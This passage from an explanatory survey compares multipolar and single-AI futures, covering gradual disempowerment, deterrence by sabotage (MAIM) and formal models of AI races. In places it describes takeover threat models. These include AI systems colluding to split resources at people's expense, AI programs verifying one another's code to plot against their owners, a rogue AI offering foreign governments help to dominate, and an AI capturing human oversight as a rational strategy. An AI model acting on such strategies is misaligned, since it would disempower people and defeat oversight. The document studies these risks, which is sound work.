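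4. One of them automates engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and the others soon replace most of their remaining staff.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need for an audit. Because consumers receive plentiful cheap goods, nobody can easily prove harm in court.
6. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies and cannot shut them down. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

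Each round of automation puts more pressure on slower companies, which leads to further automation. Critch varies the details to show that the result does not depend on them. In some versions, companies automate engineers before managers, or banks automate to keep their customers. In another, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or lose importance, as in the example of a ban in half the market. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI system suitable preferences.

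In the discussion of Critch's story, Christiano asked where the harm would come from if the companies had aligned AI. An aligned company could also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. It could then use its wealth to serve its shareholders' wishes, which presumably include staying alive. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque parameters that training tuned for productive business rather than human welfare. The companies are therefore misaligned in Christiano's sense, even though none is hostile at the start.

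Externalities are a partial answer to Christiano. Every shareholder wants breathable air, but one company's effect on the atmosphere is small, so an obedient AI might go on depleting it for profit. Shareholders could all prefer a limit and still fail to agree on one. Aligned AI advisers might help them negotiate, which makes this outcome less likely if alignment works well, but the advisers would do less for people who own no shares.

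### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to function, and that AI would weaken this dependence in all three.

Companies replace workers with AI because keeping strict human oversight makes them less competitive. Labour has received around 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy. If wages fall, people have less money to spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. The shift to AI can speed up even before AI has replaced anyone, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

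States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that taxes AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that rely on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. In culture, an ideology that destroys its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without human followers.

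These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which brings looser rules, more automation and higher profits. Protecting people in one area may also make them more vulnerable in another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it solves an economic problem but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden.

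They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain basic goods because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The argument for relative disempowerment is stronger, since it requires only that AI-run activity grows faster than everything else. Absolute disempowerment also requires that property rights, public support and charity all fail to secure the small share that people need to live.

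*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI systems acting alone. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each decision to replace human judgement with AI can look reasonable and remain well controlled. The paper adds that markets do little to prevent such changes, because businesses hardly treat losses such as the dignity of work as risks.

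*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a real weakness, because the disruption could itself interrupt progress. Mass unemployment might reduce the consumer demand that pays for investment in AI, or voters might restrict AI while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a country which restricts AI risks falling behind its rivals, but this is persuasive only if governments cannot agree on a common rule.

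### Whether law and property can cap the gains

Taxes and regulation might limit the gains from competition. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity called an "A-corp" for AI agents and defends the idea against the charge that it would speed up disempowerment. It argues that governments could tax AI systems and direct the money to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might distort the economy less than taxes on people, since an AI may not respond by working less. People would also keep the vote and the power to regulate AI. Grace discusses another proposal, which would give every citizen a portfolio of shares at 18 so that everyone receives part of the income from capital.

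These measures would work best if governments adopted them early. Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while politicians rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that it is circular to control AI agents through rules and institutions that AI agents help to make. But some of the protections do not require governments to understand every AI system. Enforcing a tax or a citizen's claim to dividends is simpler than judging what an AI is really trying to do.

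*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* sets out when legal protection would stop working. Let *d* be what an AI would lose without human cooperation, *c* the cost to it of a conflict with humans, and *h* the share of resources that humans need. If the AI does not care about people, law protects them only while

*d* + *c* > *h*.

Suppose that people need 5 percent of all resources, that an AI gains 3 percent from their cooperation, and that it would lose 4 percent in a conflict with them. The AI does better by respecting the law, because it would lose 7 percent in order to take 5. If human cooperation becomes worthless, the AI would lose only 4 percent, so it gains by taking what people have. Trade therefore stops protecting people once they have nothing to offer. This is the paper's reply to Hanson, and to Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems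 legal rights so that both sides benefit from trade.

The paper argues that even if AI makes the economy so large that people need only a tiny fraction of it, growth gives an indifferent AI no reason to provide that fraction. But growth does reduce *h*, so the prospect of even a small loss from conflict might be enough to protect people. With many AI systems, the size of that loss depends partly on whether rival powers would defend people or one another.

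Ending the competition might not prevent disempowerment either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with no rivals and no hostile goal could bring about the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people have authority in name only. An AI that aims to improve human welfare may calculate that capturing human oversight would reduce welfare very little by its own measure, and so treat it as a rational strategy.

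## Whether rival powers could hold one another in check

People who prefer a multipolar outcome usually accept that competition is dangerous, but they think an unchecked winner would be worse. If one AI system, company or government can overrule everyone else, nobody can correct a mistake in its aims. When there are several powers, each has a reason to stop the others from taking complete control.

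### What could go wrong under one power

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that the more power an organisation holds, the more people gain by taking it over from within, and that the contest for control favours the ruthless. A singleton that began with good intentions could therefore end up under someone who has none, whose values might then become permanent. The essay also argues that a lone project would test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups would, so a deceptive system could fool it more easily.

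Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay ahead in AI partly because he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls this fear reasonable but argues that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. A company would pose a similar danger if its executives controlled the only superintelligent system, because the government would have no comparable system to help it enforce the law.

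Rivalry between states doesn't prevent dictatorship by itself, because each state could have its own dictator. But it leaves other countries where a dictator's opponents can find refuge and support. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that concentrated power has been associated with totalitarianism and genocide in the past, while divided institutions have proved more resilient. This evidence comes from individual states, since no government has ever ruled the whole world.

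### How much a friendly minority could do

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would do better with many systems, because the aligned ones would advocate for them and because even weak parties can have influence within a coalition, as small states do.

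The size of the improvement depends on how many aligned systems it takes to protect people. The chances below assume twenty equally powerful systems, each independently 10 percent likely to be aligned.

| Aligned systems needed | Chance that at least this many are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

Suppose AI systems have equal power and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned. If two aligned systems are enough to protect people, people are six times as likely to be safe with twenty systems as with one. If five are needed, people are safer with a single system. In a very large population, close to 10 percent of the systems will be aligned, so safety depends almost entirely on whether aligned systems can protect people with a tenth of the power.

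These figures also hold only if each system's alignment is independent of the others'. But developers use similar training methods, so a flaw in those methods could leave every system misaligned. If all twenty are aligned or misaligned together, the chance of safety is 10 percent, the same as with one system.

Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that a multipolar world lets people learn from failure. The builders of a singleton have to get its aims right the first time, but if one AI among many is faulty, people can build a better one. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned OpenAI's GPT-4 without seeing it or its precursors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. Societies also survive with some criminals in them, and a population of mostly aligned AI systems might similarly contain a few rogue ones. Learning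 from failure works only if early failures are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice.

### Why a leader might not attack

In the simplest version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leading AI always attacks its rival. In a fuller version, it compares an attack with leaving the rival alone. Let *V* be the value it places on winning, *F* on attacking and failing, and *N* on not attacking. It attacks if its chance of winning is greater than

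(*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*).

Suppose an AI values a successful attack at 100 and not attacking at 40. If a failed attack would still leave it with 30, it will attack when its chance of winning is above 14 percent. If retaliation and lost trade would reduce the value of failure to −100, it will attack only when that chance is above 70 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leading AI will almost always attack unless failure brings a substantial penalty.

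Additional rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leading AI has to defeat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. In one example, the leader has at least a 92 percent chance of defeating a single rival. If it had exactly that chance against each of ten rivals, and the outcomes were independent, it would defeat all ten only 43 percent of the time. A security flaw shared by all ten would remove much of this protection. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself first, since its attack may fail and a rival may already be preparing one.

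Weaker rivals can also join forces against a leader. Millidge compares competition between AIs to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a small early lead usually grows until one player controls everything. When several people play, however, the weaker ones tend to form an alliance against the leader. A leading AI might likewise be able to defeat any one of its rivals but not several at once. The rivals would have to recognise the danger and unite before the leader became stronger than all of them combined. In Millidge's experience, such games often settle into a permanent war between two nearly equal alliances. A war like that between AIs would prevent a singleton, but humanity could become what Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a "civilian casualty".

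### Fighting before the balance shifts

Rivals may go to war even if both know that a peaceful settlement would leave them better off. The political scientist James Fearon gave several explanations for this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). One is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise convincingly not to use its strength later.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 100 points in each of five periods. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning now, but only a 20 percent chance after its rival's next advance. Fighting would reduce its payoff by 10 points per period.

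1. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 in total.
2. If it waits, it can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per period from fighting. The rival then has no reason to offer it more than that.
3. The most that peace can offer is therefore the whole prize in the first period and 0.1 in each of the other four, or 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4.

The weaker state fights, even though both sides would prefer a peaceful division. If it received 0.4 in every period, it would get its 2.0 without a war, and the rival would keep 3.0, compared with at most 2.5 from fighting. But the weaker state can foresee that the rival, after its advance, would want to give 0.1 instead of 0.4.

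Small changes to the example can preserve the peace.

| Change | Fighting now | Best offer in peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| The chance of winning falls only to 35% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The chance falls to 35% in period two and 20% in period three | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fighting costs 0.3 per period | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last three rows, the state no longer gains by fighting, so smaller advances, slower advances and more damaging wars all favour peace. The speed of AI progress matters here because a gradual advance leaves time for a new bargain at each stage, whereas speed cancels out of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality.

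With advanced AI, the weaker state might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which a leading country uses its AI to threaten another country's survival. The paper's proposals for reassuring rivals include diplomacy, rules on war powers, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern an AI's behaviour. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could bind it once it was dominant, because international pressure would no longer work. A possible exception is an AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks any successor without the same rule. But rivals would need to be able to verify that the AI had this rule, and the United States might not want to limit itself so firmly.

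### Three risks of a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race between the United States and China would expose both to three risks. Either country may lose the race anyway, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the winning AI. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but loss of control is new and would make victory worthless. A country that fears defeat has reason both to neglect safety and to attack, so one risk can increase the others.

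War could start through miscalculation. Governments can count an opponent's missiles, but AI capability is hard to measure, so both sides may think they would win. One side might not know that a hidden cyberattack had disabled some of its weapons. A race could also encourage states to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons to save time in a crisis.

The paper is less sure that a state would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack may not eliminate a rival's programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might accept that risk again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share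 of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers a first strike can still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this as a formula. If a first strike succeeds with probability π, costs *I* to carry out and brings damage *D* if it fails, an attacker gains only if the prize is worth more than

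[*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π.

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is 10 percent. The paper argues that this protection is missing in a race to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A successful leader would dominate the loser too completely for the loser to retaliate. If the leader lost control of its AI, the loser would suffer the same catastrophe, so staying out of the race wouldn't keep it safe.

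A state with an AI lead could safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival only if advanced AI could overcome the rival's arsenal. Some writers fear that it could, by finding submarines and mobile launchers or making missile defence nearly perfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Fearon's more recent argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even against a superintelligence. Delaney also thinks that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every weapon would probably leave dozens ready for use. If Fearon and Delaney are right, an AI lead would bring wealth and influence but not safe conquest. Mistaken fears of a disarming strike could still make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

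In cyberwarfare, low investment by both sides tends to favour attackers and high investment may favour defenders, according to research by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, both sides are equally likely to find each one, and defenders repair whatever they find. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker has an 85 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. The attacker's chance rises above 99 percent if each side has a 50 percent chance of finding each flaw, but falls to 18 percent if each side has a 99 percent chance. AI that could find almost every flaw would therefore help defenders, but attackers might do better for some time before AI became that capable.

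Biological weapons may be harder to defend against, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to distribute a vaccine. Millidge thinks it is uncertain whether attackers would have the advantage even here, since they have to work in secret and defenders would have AI nearly as capable as theirs. A balance of power needs an adequate defence against every serious kind of attack, so strong computer security would not make up for weak protection against disease.

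### AI systems that side with one another

Rival AI systems might also cooperate at people's expense. If two equally matched systems fought over 100 units of resources and destroyed 20, each could expect 40. If they agreed to split everything instead, each would get 50 and people would get nothing. Millidge thinks that AI systems caught in a stalemate would have an obvious way out, which is to share resources in proportion to their power.

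AI systems might find it easier than governments to make agreements that last. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes programs that can predict whether a partner will keep an agreement by reading its code. It suggests that AI assistants could use this ability to help people cooperate. This could solve Fearon's commitment problem, but it would also help AI systems trust one another in a plot against their owners.

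A plot by AI systems against people can fail if one of them reveals it. If each of ten systems had an independent 20 percent chance of warning people, at least one would do so 89 percent of the time. If the ten were copies of the same model, they might all make the same choice, and the chance would remain 20 percent. Rivalry therefore protects people better if the systems differ in design and training, and if some of them have reason to prefer that people stay in charge.

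Competition between states also gives a rogue AI potential allies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its code and detailed instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. It would need only one government to accept, a problem that also arises with many independent builders.

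### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot trust one another's promises might rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence. If both sides expect this, neither has much to gain from seeking that dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it succeeds.

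The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. The state that feels threatened would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. This gradual escalation would give the rival several chances to back down.

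For the threat to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to damage it. They could rely on espionage at first, and later agree to inspections of data centres and checks on the location of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that current projects are vulnerable enough, because they depend on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that are hard to move underground. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might want developers to stop short of the strictest security, so that rivals can keep watching them, and might prefer data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

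Much of the criticism concerns the trigger. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that others can monitor and a credible, sufficiently costly threat. He argues that an intelligence recursion comes too late to be a good red line. It might also develop gradually, as AI takes over one research task after another, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but under MAIM a state obtains them by threatening sabotage, and it needs information before it can make that threat convincingly. Abecassis therefore prefers earlier limits on things that are easier to observe, such as chip production and large concentrations of computing power.

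Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think deterrence can work without an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a cyberattacker knows it is attacking, whereas an AI developer may cross a line while doing what it regards as ordinary research.

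Sabotage might also be too weak. According to Abecassis, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and developers can restore a damaged AI model from an earlier copy. In the simulated crises he had seen, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them. A delay could still preserve a balance between rivals, since losing six months removes a six-month lead. It would do less to prevent loss of control, because both sides might eventually build the dangerous system.

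Stronger attacks bring a greater risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, add that a country loses about as much by stopping voluntarily as by being attacked, since its programme ends either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create a danger of war, and that MAIM would at least give states ways to signal and negotiate first. That is a good defence unless advocating MAIM makes states more willing to attack one another's projects.

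Other proposals would deter sabotage itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that the United States commit to responses such as sanctions if another state steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. If such threats worked, they would also discourage the attacks that MAIM depends on. To follow both policies, states would have to treat ordinary AI infrastructure differently from a bid for superintelligence, and they would again need a way to tell the two apart.

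In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. In a later review, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these personal estimates give about a 25 percent chance that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would delay superintelligence by at least six months.

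### When a balance would be safer than a single winner

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a multipolar outcome but concede that a single gamble on one AI might be safer than persistent conflict among many. Which is safer depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe in the multipolar world. If a single dominant AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned and is otherwise fatal, a multipolar world with a constant hazard of 1 percent a year offers a better chance of survival for about 230 years. At 10 percent a year, its advantage lasts only about 23 years. If the single AI had an even chance of being aligned, these periods would shrink to about 69 and 7 years.

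The supporters of a balance of power would therefore be right if people could use the time it gives them to lower the hazard or to make a later singleton safer. Power would also have to shift slowly enough for rivals to renegotiate, and defences would have to be good enough that an attacker would lose more by failing than it could hope to gain. The AI systems would have to differ enough that they neither fail in the same way nor unite against people. Close competition helps to prevent a decisive lead, but it protects people only if the competitors don't neglect safety to keep up.

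Critics of a balance of power would be right if a single attack that required few resources could disable every rival, if each breakthrough created a brief opportunity for conquest, or if the annual risk of catastrophe stayed high. A singleton would be especially attractive if its builders could show beforehand that it was aligned and that no individual or faction could take it over. Without that assurance, the argument against a balance does not yet justify letting whoever leads the race rule the world.

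The disagreement also affects which safety measures are useful. Millidge notes that many precautions against takeover by a misaligned AI would also prevent an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. Better computer security, for example, makes a multipolar outcome more likely whether or not the leading AI is aligned.

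## How the number of rivals changes speed and safety in formal models

Several formal models show when competition leads rivals to neglect safety. They build on the economics of patent races, in which firms decide how much to spend on an invention that only one of them can own. As in a patent race, the loser of an AI race loses its investment, but it may also suffer a disaster that the winner caused. Each rival therefore has to weigh its chance of winning against a risk of disaster that depends partly on what the others do.

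The three main models differ in what rivals compete with: skill, a limited pool of resources, or their own computing power. In all three, each rival chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that models of this kind leave out whether rivals can observe one another and slow down together.

### Teams of unequal skill

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models *N* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

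Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, each considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping a few precautions.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader's safety level follows from what the second team would gain by overtaking it:

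1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be about *s* − Δ.
2. If the second team accepts defeat, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. Overtaking does not pay if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader takes only 30 percent of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, the same lead allows 60 percent safety, and the risk falls to 40 percent.

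To find the average risk, suppose that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. The *N* teams divide this range into *N* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is *µ*/(*N* + 1). When *µ* is no larger than *e*, the average risk of disaster is therefore

1 − *µ*/[*e*(*N* + 1)].

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the leader has a smaller lead to give up for safety.

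Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know even their own. A team with no information raises its chance of winning by 1/*µ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But giving up safety also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*N*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*eN*). The next table gives the average risk of disaster in all three cases when *µ* is 1.

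| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the risk is higher with five teams than with two, and lower enmity always reduces it. The risk here is lowest when teams lack information, although this may not hold once rivals can respond to one another's choices.

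Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when skill matters much more than risk-taking. If *µ* is 5, *e* is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five than among two.

The percentages depend on the model's safety scale, on which a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. They are useful for comparing cases but are not estimates of the danger from AI. The model also counts only the winner's safety, so a careless team that comes second does no harm.

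Enmity is the input that people could most easily change. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a pledge by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing then matters less because the winner keeps less. If developers pledge half the prize and consider the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. With *µ* = 1 and public information, the risk of disaster drops from 67 to 49 percent for two teams and from 83 to 73 percent for five. They propose that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no developer need fear being the only one to give. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

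### A fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong's model, luck determines a team's capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual work. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of building AGI first, while resources put into safety lower the risk of "doom" but delay the firm.

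If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that building AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that succeeds, but the firms still race.

A simple example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that building AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that a catastrophe is worth −200 to every firm, and that whoever builds AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, so all the firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that loses to a rival can expect −80, because it bears the same risk without a chance of the prize. If it believes that somebody will build AGI anyway, it prefers to do so itself. As Dziuda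 explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (2026), a firm that leaves the market remains exposed to the catastrophe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds the same behaviour in a separate model and calls the conditions that produce it a "suicide region". It suggests that liability could still deter launches that risk extinction, because a developer cannot tell in advance whether a failure would cause extinction or a smaller disaster that it would have to pay for.

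In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of firms is above the critical number, but safer if there are fewer firms, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care.

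These results assume a fixed pool of resources, so a new firm takes resources from the existing ones. That assumption fits an industry short of chips, at least for a time. It fits less well when a new competitor attracts investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab's computing power does not depend on how many rivals it has. Each lab puts a fixed 5 percent of that power into safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

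Moving more slowly gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and a year of their work cuts the later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But it also exposes people to already dangerous systems for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra research is usually larger than the harm from longer exposure, so delay saves lives on balance. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and neither competing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down.

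Gan measures the benefit of delay by *V*, the reduction in total hazard from one more month. A lab that considers delaying by a month, while its rivals do not, compares *V* with what it would lose:

1. Each of the *N* labs causes an equal share of the hazard. One lab's delay therefore reduces the total by only *V*/*N*, and its chance of surviving to enjoy its profits rises in that proportion.
2. The lab receives its profits a month later, which costs it *r*, the monthly discount rate.
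3. The lab becomes less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. A month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by *e*^*k*, where *e* is now the usual mathematical constant, so *k* measures the value of a head start. When all labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected profits by a proportion of about *k*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
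4. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change, the whole reduction in hazard counts, and the hurdle is only *r*.

With three labs, *r* = 0.25 percent, *k* = 7.5 percent and *π* = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of it and discounting for 0.25. The other 0.5 points come from the externality, since each lab ignores two thirds of the hazard it creates.

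Adding labs raises both parts of the hurdle, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. Gan calculated how much computing power the labs would then put into capability research and what would result.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Share of computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
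| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The risk stops rising at four labs because labs in the model can put at most 95 percent of their resources into capability research. The other 5 percent goes to safety research, which leaves nothing for serving customers. A real company could hardly do this, since it would have no revenue, but the labs in the model care only about what they earn at the end.

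The common rule nearly halts capability research at first. It gives that research 0.06 percent of the available computing power, which doubles every six months and grows about 2,900-fold over the 69 months. Governments might not accept so long a delay. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best rule would give capability research 7.7 percent of computing power and leave a 47 percent risk.

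### Assumed numbers and a lower risk

The most striking figures for three labs are inputs to Gan's model. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. Gan also takes from it the assumption that the risk would fall to 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, and uses that figure to work out how much safety research achieves. All of these figures are judgements about a hypothetical future.

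Gan also assumed the growth of computing power, the discount rate, the prize's share of industry value and that three racing labs put 50 percent of computing power into research. Gan then chose *k* so that three labs would want to race at exactly that speed. At the resulting value, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two others wins the prize 55 percent of the time. No market data went into this estimate. The model itself produces the figures for other numbers of labs and for the common rule, and these hold only if the inputs are right.

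Because the 75 percent figure is so high, Gan repeats the calculation with a baseline risk of 25 percent.

| | 75% baseline | 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap between racing and a common rule | 69 points | 21 points |
| Racing hurdle per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest | 65% | 44% |
| Part of the gap due to the externality | 35% | 56% |

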